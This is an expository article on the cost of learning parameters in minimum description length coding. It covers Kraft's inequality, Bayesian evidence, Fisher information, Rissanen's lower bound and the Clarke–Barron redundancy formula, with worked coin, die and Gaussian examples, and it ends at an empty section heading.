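# The cost of learning parameters: stochastic complexity, Bayesian evidence and the asymptotic results of Clarke, Barron and MacKay

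## What is the cost of learning, and how is it measured in code length?

A statistical model with unknown parameters is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters. Anyone using the model has to learn from the data which distribution fits, so the model's description of the data is longer than it would be if the best distribution were known in advance. The extra length is the cost of learning the parameters. The statisticians Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen and the physicist David MacKay worked out its size for large samples, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and statisticians use their results to choose between models with different numbers of parameters.

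Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and 1,000 tosses give exactly 700 heads. A sender wants to transmit the sequence in as few bits as possible. If sender and receiver both know the bias, about 881 bits are enough. If neither knows it, a good code needs about 886, so the cost of learning the bias is about five bits. That code is still about 114 bits shorter than one that treats the coin as fair, which uses one bit per toss. The comparison comes out differently with only ten tosses, a case small enough to work through in full.

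### Why a code length is minus a log probability

A binary code gives each possible message its own string of zeros and ones. The receiver must be able to see where one string stops and the next starts, so no string may be the beginning of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a small example of such a "prefix code": 0 for a, 10 for b, 11 for c. Short strings are scarce under this rule, because once 0 stands for a, every other string has to begin with 1. The Kraft inequality puts a number on the scarcity. If message x has a string of L(x) bits, then

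Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all messages. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, explain this with a random walk. Draw the code as a tree, with each string a path from the root to a leaf, and toss a fair coin at every fork. The walk ends at the leaf for x with probability 2^(−L(x)), and the probabilities of different endings cannot add up to more than one. In the example they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so there is no room for a fourth message.

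Conversely, Claude Shannon showed how to turn any probability distribution P over messages into a prefix code that gives each message x a length of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds less than one bit to the entire message, and papers in the field leave it out. A code length is therefore another way to write a probability, with more likely messages getting shorter strings. Natural logarithms give lengths in nats instead of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Lengths below are in nats unless the text says bits.

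One consequence is that no code shortens everything. If a fair coin produces the data, Grünwald shows, the chance that a code fixed beforehand saves more than k bits is below 2^(−k), which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. A sender who wants short strings for some sequences has to accept long ones for others, and the question is which sequences to favour. If the data really come from P, the code built from P has the shortest average length. A sender who uses another distribution Q pays an average excess of

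D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. For a coin with bias 0.7 that the sender assumes is fair, it is 0.082 nats, or 0.119 bits, per toss, which accounts for the difference between 881 and 1,000 bits in the example above.

### Likelihood, prior and evidence

Now let the bias be unknown and call it θ. A particular sequence x with h heads and t tails has probability

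p(x|θ) = θ^h (1−θ)^t.

This is called the likelihood when it is treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed. In *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*, Ly, Marsman and colleagues (2017) use the ten tosses 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means heads. The slope of the log likelihood is h/θ − t/(1−θ), which is zero at θ = h/n. The maximum likelihood estimate, written θ̂, is therefore the observed frequency of heads, 0.7. The code built from θ = 0.7 describes the ten tosses in 6.11 nats, while the code for a fair coin takes 6.93 nats.

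No code can reach the best-fit length on every sequence. A sender who picks θ after seeing the data has not yet told the receiver which θ to use, and the arithmetic shows the same obstacle. For a single toss the estimate is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so each outcome has a maximised likelihood of 1, and the two add up to 2. Lengths built from these numbers violate the Kraft inequality. (Dividing by the sum repairs them and gives the normalized maximum likelihood code, which a later section takes up.)

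The Bayesian repair is to average. Before seeing any data, the statistician chooses a prior density w(θ) that spreads weight over the possible parameter values. The evidence is the likelihood averaged with that weight:

M(x) = ∫ p(x|θ) w(θ) dθ.

M(x) is also called the marginal likelihood or the Bayes mixture. It does not depend on θ, so M is a single distribution over data sequences and −ln M(x) is a valid code length. For the coin with a uniform prior, w(θ) = 1, the integral equals h! t!/(n+1)!. Seven heads in ten tosses give M(x) = 7! 3!/11! = 1/1320, which is a code length of 7.19 nats.

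The code length depends on the prior. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) uses the density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))) for binary data, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. With that prior, the same ten tosses take 7.51 nats to encode.

### Three ways to code with an unknown parameter

The oldest method is to send the parameter first and then the data. Grünwald illustrates it with nine candidate biases, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Naming one of the nine takes ln 9 = 2.20 nats and the tosses then take 6.11 at θ = 0.7, for a total of 8.31. If the sender lists only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the name takes 1.10 nats and the fit is slightly worse at 6.17, but the total falls to 7.27. A more precise parameter takes longer to name, and too much precision adds more to the name than it saves on the data. For large samples, the best balance gives the half-logarithm term per parameter,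 which the next section derives.

A second method is to average over the parameters and code with the resulting mixture. Averaging the likelihoods of the nine biases with equal weight gives a code length of 7.08 nats, against 8.31 for the two-part code with the same list. The mixture code is never longer than the two-part code, because the mixture probability is a sum of nine non-negative terms and the two-part code uses only the largest. The two-part code reserves nine different strings for each sequence, although the sender needs only one.

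A two-part message can avoid this waste. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes one in which the sender first states the number of heads and then which arrangement of them occurred. Ten tosses have 11 possible counts of heads, and seven heads can be arranged in 120 ways. With equal-length codes at both steps, the message length is ln 11 + ln 120 = ln 1320, which is exactly the length given by the evidence with a uniform prior.

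The third method is to predict. The sender codes the tosses one at a time, each with a probability forecast based on the tosses before it. The receiver has already decoded those earlier tosses and can make the same forecast, so the parameter never needs to be sent. This looks like a different idea from averaging, but the chain rule of probability connects them. Any joint probability factors into conditional ones, and taking logarithms gives

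−ln M(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −ln M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities given to each outcome based on the outcomes before it. For the coin with a uniform prior, these probabilities follow Laplace's rule, which says that after m tosses with h heads, the probability of heads next is (h+1)/(m+2). For the ten tosses above, the rule gives the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 4/7, 5/8, 1/3, 3/5 and 7/11, and their product is again 1/1320.

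Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, stress the converse, that every strategy for forecasting outcomes one at a time defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, and hence a code. But forecasting with the raw frequency of heads fails at the second toss here, because after one head the frequency is 1, so tails gets probability zero and the code length is infinite. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one extra head and one extra tail to the counts. Grünwald and Roos note that the exact match between such a simple correction and the evidence is special to the coin and its many-sided relatives. In other models, forecasts from a smoothed estimate are usually similar to those of the mixture but not identical.

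| Code for seven heads in ten tosses | Nats | Bits | Excess over best fit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit in hindsight, θ = 0.7 (not available as a code) | 6.11 | 8.81 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 6.93 | 10.00 | 0.82 |
| Two-part code, nine biases | 8.31 | 11.98 | 2.20 |
| Mixture over the same nine biases | 7.08 | 10.21 | 0.97 |
| Evidence with uniform prior, or Laplace's rule | 7.19 | 10.37 | 1.08 |

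### Redundancy and regret

The last column of the table is the regret: the extra code length on given data compared with the best-fitting parameters in the model. For a code built from a distribution Q, it is

−ln Q(x) + ln p(x|θ̂).

Redundancy, by contrast, is defined by assuming that a true parameter θ generated the data. It is the average excess in code length over the code built from that θ, taken across all the data sets that θ might produce. This equals the relative entropy between the true distribution of the n observations and Q. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) recount in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* that Clarke and Barron studied this quantity with a Bayesian mixture as Q, which makes it the redundancy of the evidence.

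Regret and redundancy are easy to confuse, but they differ even in the simplest case. For the evidence with a uniform prior, the regret on seven heads in ten is 1.08 nats, while the redundancy for ten tosses of a coin with bias 0.7 is 0.62. Part of the reason is that redundancy uses an easier benchmark, the true parameter, which never fits the data better than the best-fitting one and usually fits worse. On unlucky data it can fit much worse. If the 0.7 coin gives three heads in ten, coding with the true bias takes 9.50 nats, more than the 7.19 needed with the evidence. The regret on the same tosses is still 1.08. For a mixture the regret cannot fall below zero, since an average of likelihoods never exceeds their maximum.

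Regret also requires fewer assumptions. Barron and colleagues keep the best fit as their target partly because anyone can calculate it from the data alone, whereas the true parameter is unknown and, outside simulations, may not exist.

### Fisher information as curvature

How much does a sender lose by naming a slightly wrong parameter? That depends on how sharply the log likelihood bends around its peak. The Fisher information I(θ) is the expected curvature per observation,

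I(θ) = −E[d² ln p(x|θ)/dθ²],

where E stands for the average over outcomes x drawn with parameter θ. For one toss of the coin the second derivative is −1/θ² after heads and −1/(1−θ)² after tails. Heads comes up with probability θ and tails with probability 1−θ, so the average, with its sign reversed, is 1/θ + 1/(1−θ), and

I(θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

The Fisher information in one coin toss is 4 for a fair coin, 4.76 at θ = 0.7 and 101 at θ = 0.01. For n independent tosses the total is n times as large, as Ly and colleagues explain.

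A small error δ in the parameter lengthens the code, on average, by the relative entropy, which is roughly ½ I(θ) δ² per observation. For the ten tosses above, naming 0.6 instead of 0.7 adds 0.216 nats. The formula gives 0.238, a fair approximation for an error that is not very small. The same error adds far more near the ends of the scale. Taking a fair coin for one with bias 0.51 adds 0.0002 nats per toss, while taking a bias of 0.01 for 0.02 adds 0.0031, about fifteen times as much. Candidate biases should therefore be closer together near 0 and 1 than in the middle. With d parameters, I(θ) becomes a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, and the added length depends on the direction of the error as well as its size.

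### The minimum description length principle

Under the minimum description length principle, a statistician chooses the model that gives the shortest code for the data. The code length must count everything the receiver needs to decode the data, so it includes the cost of learning the parameters.

Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method ten years earlier, which Wallace later named minimum message length. According to Grünwald, Rissanen knew of that work but developed his ideas mostly independently, influenced more by Hirotugu Akaike's work on model selection and Andrei Kolmogorov's on complexity. In *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, Lanterman (2000) says the two schools disagree mainly about what to minimise. Wallace accepted minimising the expected code length under an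 assumed distribution, which could be a subjective Bayesian one. Rissanen did not want to assume that any of the models had generated the data, and sought codes that minimised the worst-case excess length over the best fit.

For the coin, the code length under unknown bias comes from the evidence with a uniform prior. After seven heads in ten tosses, the principle selects the fair coin, because its code length is 6.93 nats, compared with 7.19 for the model with unknown bias. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it selects the model with unknown bias, which needs 886 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fair coin. The frequency of heads is the same in both cases, but in the longer sequence the better fit saves far more code length than the free parameter adds.

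## Why does each parameter cost half the logarithm of the sample size?

Learning the coin's bias costs 1.08 nats over ten tosses and about 3.3 nats over a thousand. The hundredfold increase in data adds only 2.2 nats, close to ½ ln 100 = 2.3. In general, a regular model with d parameters costs about (d/2) ln n to learn from n observations, plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. We can derive this figure either by finding how many digits of each parameter are worth sending or by adding up the losses of a forecaster who never sends the parameters.

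### How precisely to send a parameter

After n tosses, the frequency of heads typically differs from the true bias by about one standard error, 1/√(nI(θ)), which shrinks like n^(−1/2). The best grid of candidate values has spacing of about this size.

To find the best precision, suppose the sender rounds the estimate to a grid with spacing s. Under a uniform prior, a grid cell of width s has probability s, so naming it takes −ln s nats. If the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cell, its mean square is s²/12. An error of δ lengthens the code for the data by about ½nIδ², so the average total cost is

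−ln s + nIs²/24.

Lanterman sets the derivative to zero and finds the best spacing, s = √(12/(nI)), or about 3.5 standard errors. For 1,000 tosses and an estimate of 0.7, that is a spacing of 0.05:

| Grid spacing | Naming the bias (nats) | Average loss from rounding (nats) | Total (nats) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 7.94 | 9.55 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.98 | 4.29 | 6.2 |
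| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.49 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 4.63 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 6.91 | 10.0 |

At the best spacing, the rounding loss is half a nat for any n, so only the length of the rounded value's name grows with the sample size. That name takes ½ ln(nI/12) nats. Quadrupling the data halves the best spacing, which doubles the number of cells and adds exactly one bit to the name. With d parameters, the sender names d such values, so the part of the message length that grows with n is (d/2) ln n nats.

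The constant term in the code length depends on how the sender chooses the grid spacing. Rissanen preferred to minimize the code length for the worst case, where the estimate falls on the edge of a cell, rather than the average over positions in the cell. In one dimension, Lanterman's account of that method gives a spacing of two standard errors and a code length about 0.55 nats longer than averaging gives, with the same ln n term.

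### The Wallace–Freeman formula

Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, turned this trade-off into a general formula for message length. In its strict form, their method divides all possible data sets into groups, gives each group one parameter value, and looks for the division with the shortest expected message. That search is infeasible for most models, so they developed an approximation:

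−ln p(x|θ) − ln w(θ) + ½ ln det[nI(θ)] + (d/2)(1 + ln κ_d).

The first term is the code length of the data once the receiver knows θ. The next two terms give the code length needed to name a cell, which is greater where the prior density is low and where the data distinguish parameters sharply. Since I(θ) is a d-by-d matrix, det[nI] equals n^d det I, and half its logarithm includes the term (d/2) ln n.

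The last term, the quantisation term, combines the rounding loss with the effect of cell shape. Here κ_d is the mean squared distance from the centre of the best-shaped cell of unit volume, divided by d. In one dimension the cell is an interval and κ₁ = 1/12. In two dimensions the best cells are hexagons, with κ₂ = 0.080, and as d grows κ_d falls towards 1/(2πe) = 0.059. The quantisation term is therefore −0.74 nats for a single parameter and approaches −0.92 nats per parameter as the number of parameters grows. Choosing the best cell shape instead of a rectangular grid saves at most 0.18 nats per parameter, whatever the sample size.

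If the sender uses the data to choose the grid, the receiver needs to know the spacing before decoding the parameter. The sender would then have to transmit the spacing too, then the precision of the spacing, and so on. Wallace and Freeman avoid this regress by replacing the curvature in the observed data with the Fisher information, which averages the curvature over possible data. Sender and receiver can then agree on a grid in advance.

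For the coin with a uniform prior, θ = (h+½)/(n+1) minimises the formula, which gives 0.682 after seven heads in ten tosses. The message length is then 7.29 nats, compared with 7.19 from the evidence. The close agreement at n = 10 is partly luck, because the best spacing is about 0.5 and the grid has only two cells.

In *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, Makalic and Schmidt (2026) give conditions under which the formula follows from the strict method. The total Fisher information must grow without limit in every direction, the relative entropy between nearby parameter values must be close to quadratic, and each cell's share of the code must match its prior probability. A redundant parameter violates the first condition because more data never determine its value, and it can add less than ½ ln n to the code length. Makalic and Schmidt also show that,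 per observation, the formula is the log likelihood plus a penalty of order 1/n. Its estimates therefore have the same large-sample distribution as maximum likelihood estimates.

A two-part code wastes some strings, as the ten-toss example showed, but the waste does not affect the leading term. Beirami and Fekri (2011), in *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences*, calculated the waste for codes that minimise the worst-case redundancy. For a coin it is about 1.05 bits, which is a lot for eight tosses, where it raises the redundancy from 1.82 to 2.86 bits, but very little for a million. When the number of parameters d is large, the waste is about ½ log₂(πd) bits in total, which is under six bits for a thousand parameters.

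### Adding up the losses of a forecaster

A sender who codes by prediction uses extra bits on average, because not knowing the parameter makes the forecasts imperfect. The redundancy of the whole message is the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between the true distribution and the forecast.

After t observations an efficient estimate, meaning one with the smallest error usually attainable in large samples, has a mean squared error of about 1/(tI). An error δ costs ½Iδ² on the next observation. The expected loss is therefore

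½ · I · 1/(tI) = 1/(2t).

The Fisher information cancels. Where the data distinguish parameters sharply, an error of a given size is more harmful, but the estimate is more accurate by the same factor. With d parameters each direction contributes 1/(2t), so the loss is d/(2t), and the sum over the sample is

(d/2)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ (d/2) ln n + a constant.

Barron and colleagues point out that other forms of coding give the same leading term. The approximation is poor for the first few observations, when there is little data to estimate from, but those steps affect only the constant.

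The sum also shows how the extra code length builds up over the sample. For one parameter, observations 11 to 100 add about 1.15 nats in total, and so do observations 101 to 1,000. Each observation in the second group adds less, but the group is ten times as large.

### Rissanen's lower bound

Both calculations describe particular codes, and a cleverer one might conceivably do better. Rissanen proved in 1984 that no code does better by a fixed fraction for most parameter values. Take any code and any small positive number ε. Then the redundancy is at least

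(1 − ε)(d/2) ln n

for every θ outside a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the parameter estimates are approximately normal around the truth, with errors of order n^(−1/2).

The proof counts the parameter values at which a code can beat the bound. Each value θ has a group of data sets whose estimates lie within a few standard errors of θ, and this group carries nearly all the probability when θ is true. A code that beats the bound at θ must give these data sets short strings, so it must assign the group a total probability of more than n^(−αd/2), for some α below one. If the values are far enough apart that their groups do not overlap, there can be at most n^(αd/2) of them, because the Kraft inequality limits the total probability to one. Each value accounts for a volume of about n^(−d/2) in parameter space, so the region where the code beats the bound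 has a volume of at most a constant times n^(−(1−α)d/2), which goes to zero as n grows.

The shrinking set may differ for each n, a weakness that Rissanen removed in *Stochastic complexity and modeling* (1986). According to the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle*, the later bound holds for all parameter values except a fixed set of volume zero.

For finite samples, the exceptions can still be common. Beirami and Fekri give an upper bound on the share of exceptions for a two-part code that removes the wasted strings and so attains the best worst-case redundancy. They weight parameter values by the Jeffreys prior, which for a coin has density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))). At n = 100, their bound allows up to 25% of coin biases to have a redundancy below half the leading term. The bound falls to 8% at n = 10,000 and 2.5% at n = 1,000,000.

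### Why there must be exceptions

If a coin is fair, the code built for a fair coin has zero redundancy for any n, so no lower bound of this kind can hold at every parameter value. The code's redundancy is also below ½ ln n for nearly fair coins, which at 1,000 tosses means biases between about 0.458 and 0.542. At a million tosses, that range narrows to within 0.002 of one half. For any fixed bias other than one half, the redundancy grows in proportion to n.

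A sender can favour the fair coin without taking that risk by giving half the probability to the fair-coin code and half to the mixture over all biases. The resulting code is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats longer than either of them, so the redundancy for a fair coin never exceeds 0.69 nats, and the redundancy for every other bias rises by at most 0.69 nats. The same construction works for an infinite list of favoured values. If every fraction between 0 and 1 gets some positive weight, the redundancy at each fraction stays bounded as n grows. Together, the fractions have zero length on the line, as the theorem requires.

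In model selection the favoured value is often zero, because setting a parameter to zero removes it from the model. Using an estimate that lies z standard errors from zero, instead of zero itself, improves the fit by about z²/2 nats. If encoding the parameter takes ½ ln n nats, including it shortens the total code only when z exceeds √(ln n), which is 2.1 at n = 100 and 3.0 at n = 10,000. But a sender can list candidate values outward from zero in steps of one standard error and give the nearest ones short codewords, whose lengths need not depend on n. *Local Asymptotics and the Minimum Description Length* (1999) analyses values within a few standard errors of zero and finds that encoding the parameter shortens the total code once its estimate is about two standard errors away. So ½ ln n nats is the right length for a typical parameter value, but more than is needed for values close to one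 that the sender singled out in advance.

### Superefficient estimators

Statisticians had met the same kind of exception in estimation. When relative entropy measures the loss, an efficient estimator has a large-sample risk, or expected loss, of d/(2n). A superefficient estimator has a lower risk at some parameter values. A standard example, due to Joseph Hodges, estimates a coin's bias by the observed frequency of heads, unless that frequency is within n^(−1/4) of one half, when it estimates exactly one half. Its error for a fair coin is almost zero in large samples, but it does worse on slightly biased coins. At n = 10,000 it treats a coin with bias 0.55 as fair, and its loss on the next toss is 0.005 nats, a hundred times the efficient value of 0.00005.

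Lucien Le Cam showed in 1953, for bounded loss functions, that the parameter values with such an advantage form a set of volume zero. Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, used Rissanen's bound to prove a corresponding result for relative entropy, which is unbounded. They turned the estimator into a code by using its estimate after each observation to forecast the next. The redundancy of this code is the sum of the estimator's risks. If the risk stayed below (1 − ε)d/(2t) at all large t for a set of parameters with positive volume, the risks would add up to a redundancy below roughly (1 − ε)(d/2) ln n throughout that set, which Rissanen's theorem rules out.

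### Three parameters and a wrong model

A four-sided die has three free probabilities, since all four must sum to 1. Suppose one face comes up with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.2 each. A model that treats the die as fair has no parameters to learn, but it loses an average of 0.054 nats per roll.

| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading cost of three parameters, (3/2) ln n | 6.9 nats (10.0 bits) | 13.8 nats (19.9 bits) |
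| Expected misfit of the fair-die model | 5.4 nats (7.8 bits) | 541 nats (781 bits) |

Going from 100 rolls to 10,000 doubles the cost of learning and multiplies the misfit by a hundred. At 10,000 rolls the fair-die model therefore gives a much longer code than the model with free probabilities. At 100 rolls the fair-die code would be 1.5 nats shorter if we counted only the leading term of the cost of learning. But with a uniform prior, the terms that do not grow with n reduce that cost by about 3.2 nats, so the model with free probabilities gives the shorter code on average.

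## What did Clarke and Barron prove?

The leading term (d/2) ln n describes how the redundancy grows but omits a constant. For the four-sided die, that constant was about −3.2 nats, almost half the size of the leading term at 100 rolls. In *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (1990), Clarke and Barron found the constant for regular models in general and showed that it depends only on the prior density and the Fisher information at the true parameter.

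Suppose n independent observations come from a model with d parameters and true parameter θ, and the sender codes them with the evidence. In the form in which Krattenthaler and Slater, in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, restate the theorem, the redundancy is

(d/2) ln(n/(2πe)) + ½ ln det I(θ) + ln(1/w(θ)) + o(1),

where o(1) stands for a remainder that goes to zero as n grows.

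According to Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, Ildar Ibragimov and Rafail Hasminskii had already estimated the constant for the redundancy averaged over the prior. In that version, the average of ln(1/w(θ)), which is the entropy of the prior, replaces the last term. Clarke (1989), in *Asymptotic cumulative risk and Bayes risk under entropy loss, with applications*, proved both the averaged version and the version for a fixed θ. The latter is more informative because it shows for which true parameters the redundancy is high.

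### What the terms mean

The factor 2πe lowers the redundancy by ½ ln(2πe) ≈ 1.42 nats per parameter in every model. The Fisher information term is large when the data clearly distinguish nearby parameter values, because the code must then identify a narrower range of values. The prior term is large when the prior gives little weight to the true parameter values.

For the die with face probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the factor 2πe contributes −4.26 nats and the Fisher information contributes +2.87. The three free probabilities fill a region of volume 1/6, so a uniform prior has density 6 and contributes −ln 6 = −1.79. These terms sum to −3.18 nats. Adding them to the leading term, (3/2) ln 100 = 6.91 nats, gives a redundancy of about 3.7 nats at 100 rolls.

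Together the terms equal minus the logarithm of the prior probability of a small region around θ. With one parameter, the region is √(2πe/(nI)) wide, or 4.13 standard errors. After 1,000 tosses of a coin with bias 0.7, a standard error is 0.0145, so the region is 0.060 wide. A uniform prior gives it probability 0.060, and −ln 0.060 is 2.8 nats, the redundancy from the formula. Balasubramanian (2008), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, calls such a region a "volume of indistinguishability", because n observations cannot reliably separate the parameter values inside it.

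The constant does not depend on the units or scale of the parameter. For example, the bias 0.7 can also be written as a log odds, ln(θ/(1−θ)) = 0.85. A small step in the log odds changes the bias by θ(1−θ) = 0.21 times as much. The prior density per unit of log odds is therefore 0.21 instead of 1, which adds 1.56 nats to the prior term. The Fisher information falls by a factor of 0.21², from 4.76 to 0.21, which lowers its term by the same 1.56 nats. The sum is 0.78 nats on either scale. With several parameters, a smooth change of scale multiplies w by the determinant of the matrix of derivatives and det I by the square of that determinant, so the ratio √(det I)/w is unchanged.

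### The proof by Laplace approximation

With one parameter, the argument takes a few lines. Dividing the evidence by the true likelihood gives

M(x)/p(x|θ) = ∫ w(θ+u) [p(x|θ+u)/p(x|θ)] du,

where u is the distance from the true parameter. Let S be the slope of the log likelihood of all n observations at θ. Near θ, the log of the ratio in square brackets is approximately

Su − ½nIu² = S²/(2nI) − ½nI(u − S/(nI))².

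The ratio is therefore close to a Gaussian curve in u. Its peak is at u = S/(nI), which is where the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ lies, and its width is 1/√(nI). For large n the curve is so narrow that the prior density barely changes across it, so w(θ) can come out of the integral. The area under the curve gives

M(x)/p(x|θ) ≈ w(θ) √(2π/(nI)) exp(S²/(2nI)).

Taking minus the logarithm, the extra code length on these data is

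½ ln(nI/(2π)) + ln(1/w(θ)) − S²/(2nI).

Only the last term depends on the data. S is a sum of n independent slopes, each with mean zero and variance I, so S² averages nI and the last term averages one half. Subtracting one half is the same as dividing by e inside the first logarithm, which turns 2π into 2πe and gives the theorem. With d parameters, the area is √((2π)^d/det(nI)) and the last term averages d/2.

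The calculation treats the posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data, as a Gaussian around θ̂. Clarke later justified this approximation in *Asymptotic normality of the posterior in relative entropy* (1999). Clarke proved that, for independent data with a smooth likelihood and prior, the relative entropy between the posterior and its limiting Gaussian tends to zero, in probability and on average.

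### What the conditions do

Clarke's thesis proves that the parts neglected in the approximation vanish as n grows, using upper and lower bounds on the integral that meet in the limit. The upper bound on the redundancy is easier to prove. Discarding every parameter value outside a small region around θ can only make the evidence smaller and the code longer, so it is enough to integrate over that region. Lattimore and Hutter use the region where nIu² is less than a constant K. By Chebyshev's inequality, this region contains at least a fraction 1 − d/K of the Gaussian's area, and K can be as large as we like once n is large enough.

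The lower bound requires the discarded part to be negligible, so the posterior must concentrate at θ. If a distant parameter value gave the same distribution as θ, the posterior would keep two peaks however much data arrived. If the peaks had equal area, the evidence would be twice as large, and the redundancy would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats below the formula's value.

Several other conditions make the Gaussian curve a good approximation near θ. The log likelihood must have continuous second derivatives, so that a quadratic approximates it there. Data drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ violate this condition, because the likelihood drops to zero when θ is below the largest observation. The error of the estimate then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the redundancy grows like ln n, twice the usual rate. Haussler and Opper derive bounds that hold without smoothness, but in smooth models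 these are too loose to give the Clarke–Barron constant.

The Fisher information must be invertible so that the curve has a finite width in every direction. Otherwise the area formula divides by zero. The true θ must also lie in the interior of the parameter space, because part of the curve is missing at the boundary. For example, a coin that always lands tails has a bias of 0, which is at the boundary, and the Fisher information there is infinite. With a uniform prior, the evidence after n tosses is 1/(n+1), so the redundancy is ln(n+1). After 1,000 tosses this is 6.9 nats, compared with 2.8 nats for a coin with a bias of 0.7.

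The prior density must be positive at θ, and it must be continuous there so that we can treat it as constant across the narrow curve. If there is one parameter and the prior density falls to zero at θ in proportion to the square of the distance from θ, the prior probability near the truth is of order n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−1/2), and the leading term becomes (3/2) ln n. The number of parameters must stay fixed as n grows, because otherwise the approximation errors can accumulate across directions.

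The theorem concerns an average over data sets, so rare data with extreme slopes must not dominate that average. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) gives conditions under which the version averaged over the prior holds. The slope of the log likelihood for one observation must have a finite moment of order slightly above two, and the largest second derivative of the log likelihood in a neighbourhood of the true parameter must have a finite mean. The prior must also be continuous, and zero outside a closed, bounded set inside the parameter space.

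Xu and Raginsky's list also requires two definitions of Fisher information to agree: the variance of the slope and the curvature of the relative entropy. The proof uses both, because the curvature sets the width of the Gaussian and the variance sets the average of S². The definitions agree in smooth models that contain the true distribution, but generally not when the model is wrong. Balasubramanian's expansion of the evidence does not need this agreement, because it is centred on the best-fitting parameters and uses the curvature of the observed log likelihood. He assumes that the best fit lies inside the parameter space and that any competing peak is lower by a fixed amount per observation.

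### Why regret and redundancy differ by d/2

The regret compares the evidence with the likelihood at θ̂ instead of at θ. The log likelihood at θ̂ is higher by S²/(2nI), exactly the term that reduced the redundancy in the proof, so the two cancel. The regret is therefore

(d/2) ln(n/(2π)) + ½ ln det I(θ̂) + ln(1/w(θ̂)) + o(1),

provided that θ̂ also lies in the interior, as Barron and colleagues point out. On 700 heads in 1,000 tosses this is 3.3 nats, half a nat more than the redundancy at a bias of 0.7. The fitted parameters follow the noise in the data as well as the signal, and each one gains half a nat on average over its true value. The gain is close to this even in small samples. Over ten tosses of the 0.7 coin, the best fit beats the true bias by an average of 0.55 nats.

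Hayashi (2015), in *Universal channel coding for general output alphabet*, derived a family of bounds that connects the two constants. He replaced relative entropy with the Rényi relative entropy,

(1/s) ln E[(p(x|θ)/M(x))^s],

which for larger s gives more weight to data on which the evidence does badly compared with the true parameter. For exponential families, a class that includes coins, dice and Gaussians, his upper bound has the constant from the regret formula minus (d/2) ln(1+s)/s. The subtracted amount is close to d/2 when s is near zero, where the Rényi version reduces to ordinary relative entropy, and it disappears as s grows. The evidence does worst against the true parameter on data for which θ is itself the best fit. On such data redundancy and regret use the same benchmark, so no gap remains.

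### A check on a Gaussian mean

The formula is easy to test when the observations are Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is a standard normal density. The Fisher information is 1. If the true mean is 0, the prior density there is 1/√(2π), and the formula simplifies to ½ ln n − ½. The evidence is itself a Gaussian distribution, so we can also compute the redundancy exactly:

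½ ln(n+1) − n/(2(n+1)).

| n | Exact redundancy (nats) | Formula (nats) | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0966 | −0.5000 | 0.5966 |
| 10 | 0.7444 | 0.6513 | 0.0931 |
| 100 | 1.8125 | 1.8026 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 2.9549 | 2.9539 | 0.0010 |

The formula fails for a single observation, where it gives a negative number although redundancy cannot be negative. From ten observations on, the error is close to 1/n. Balasubramanian's expansion has corrections of this order for smooth models. They come from the third and fourth derivatives of the log likelihood and the shape of the prior near the peak. Here the log likelihood is exactly quadratic, so only the shape of the prior matters.

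If the true mean is 3, far in the tail of the prior, the exact redundancy at n = 100 rises to 6.268 nats and the formula gives 6.303. Nearly all of the increase comes from ln(1/w(θ)), which is 4.5 nats higher than at the centre. More data do not remove this extra redundancy, but the amount per observation shrinks.

The gap between regret and redundancy is exactly half a nat in this model. With a true mean of 0 and n = 100, the average regret is 2.3125 nats. The extra code length compared with coding by the true mean varies between data sets. It is negative on about 3% of them, where the evidence gives the shorter code.

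### Betting and testing

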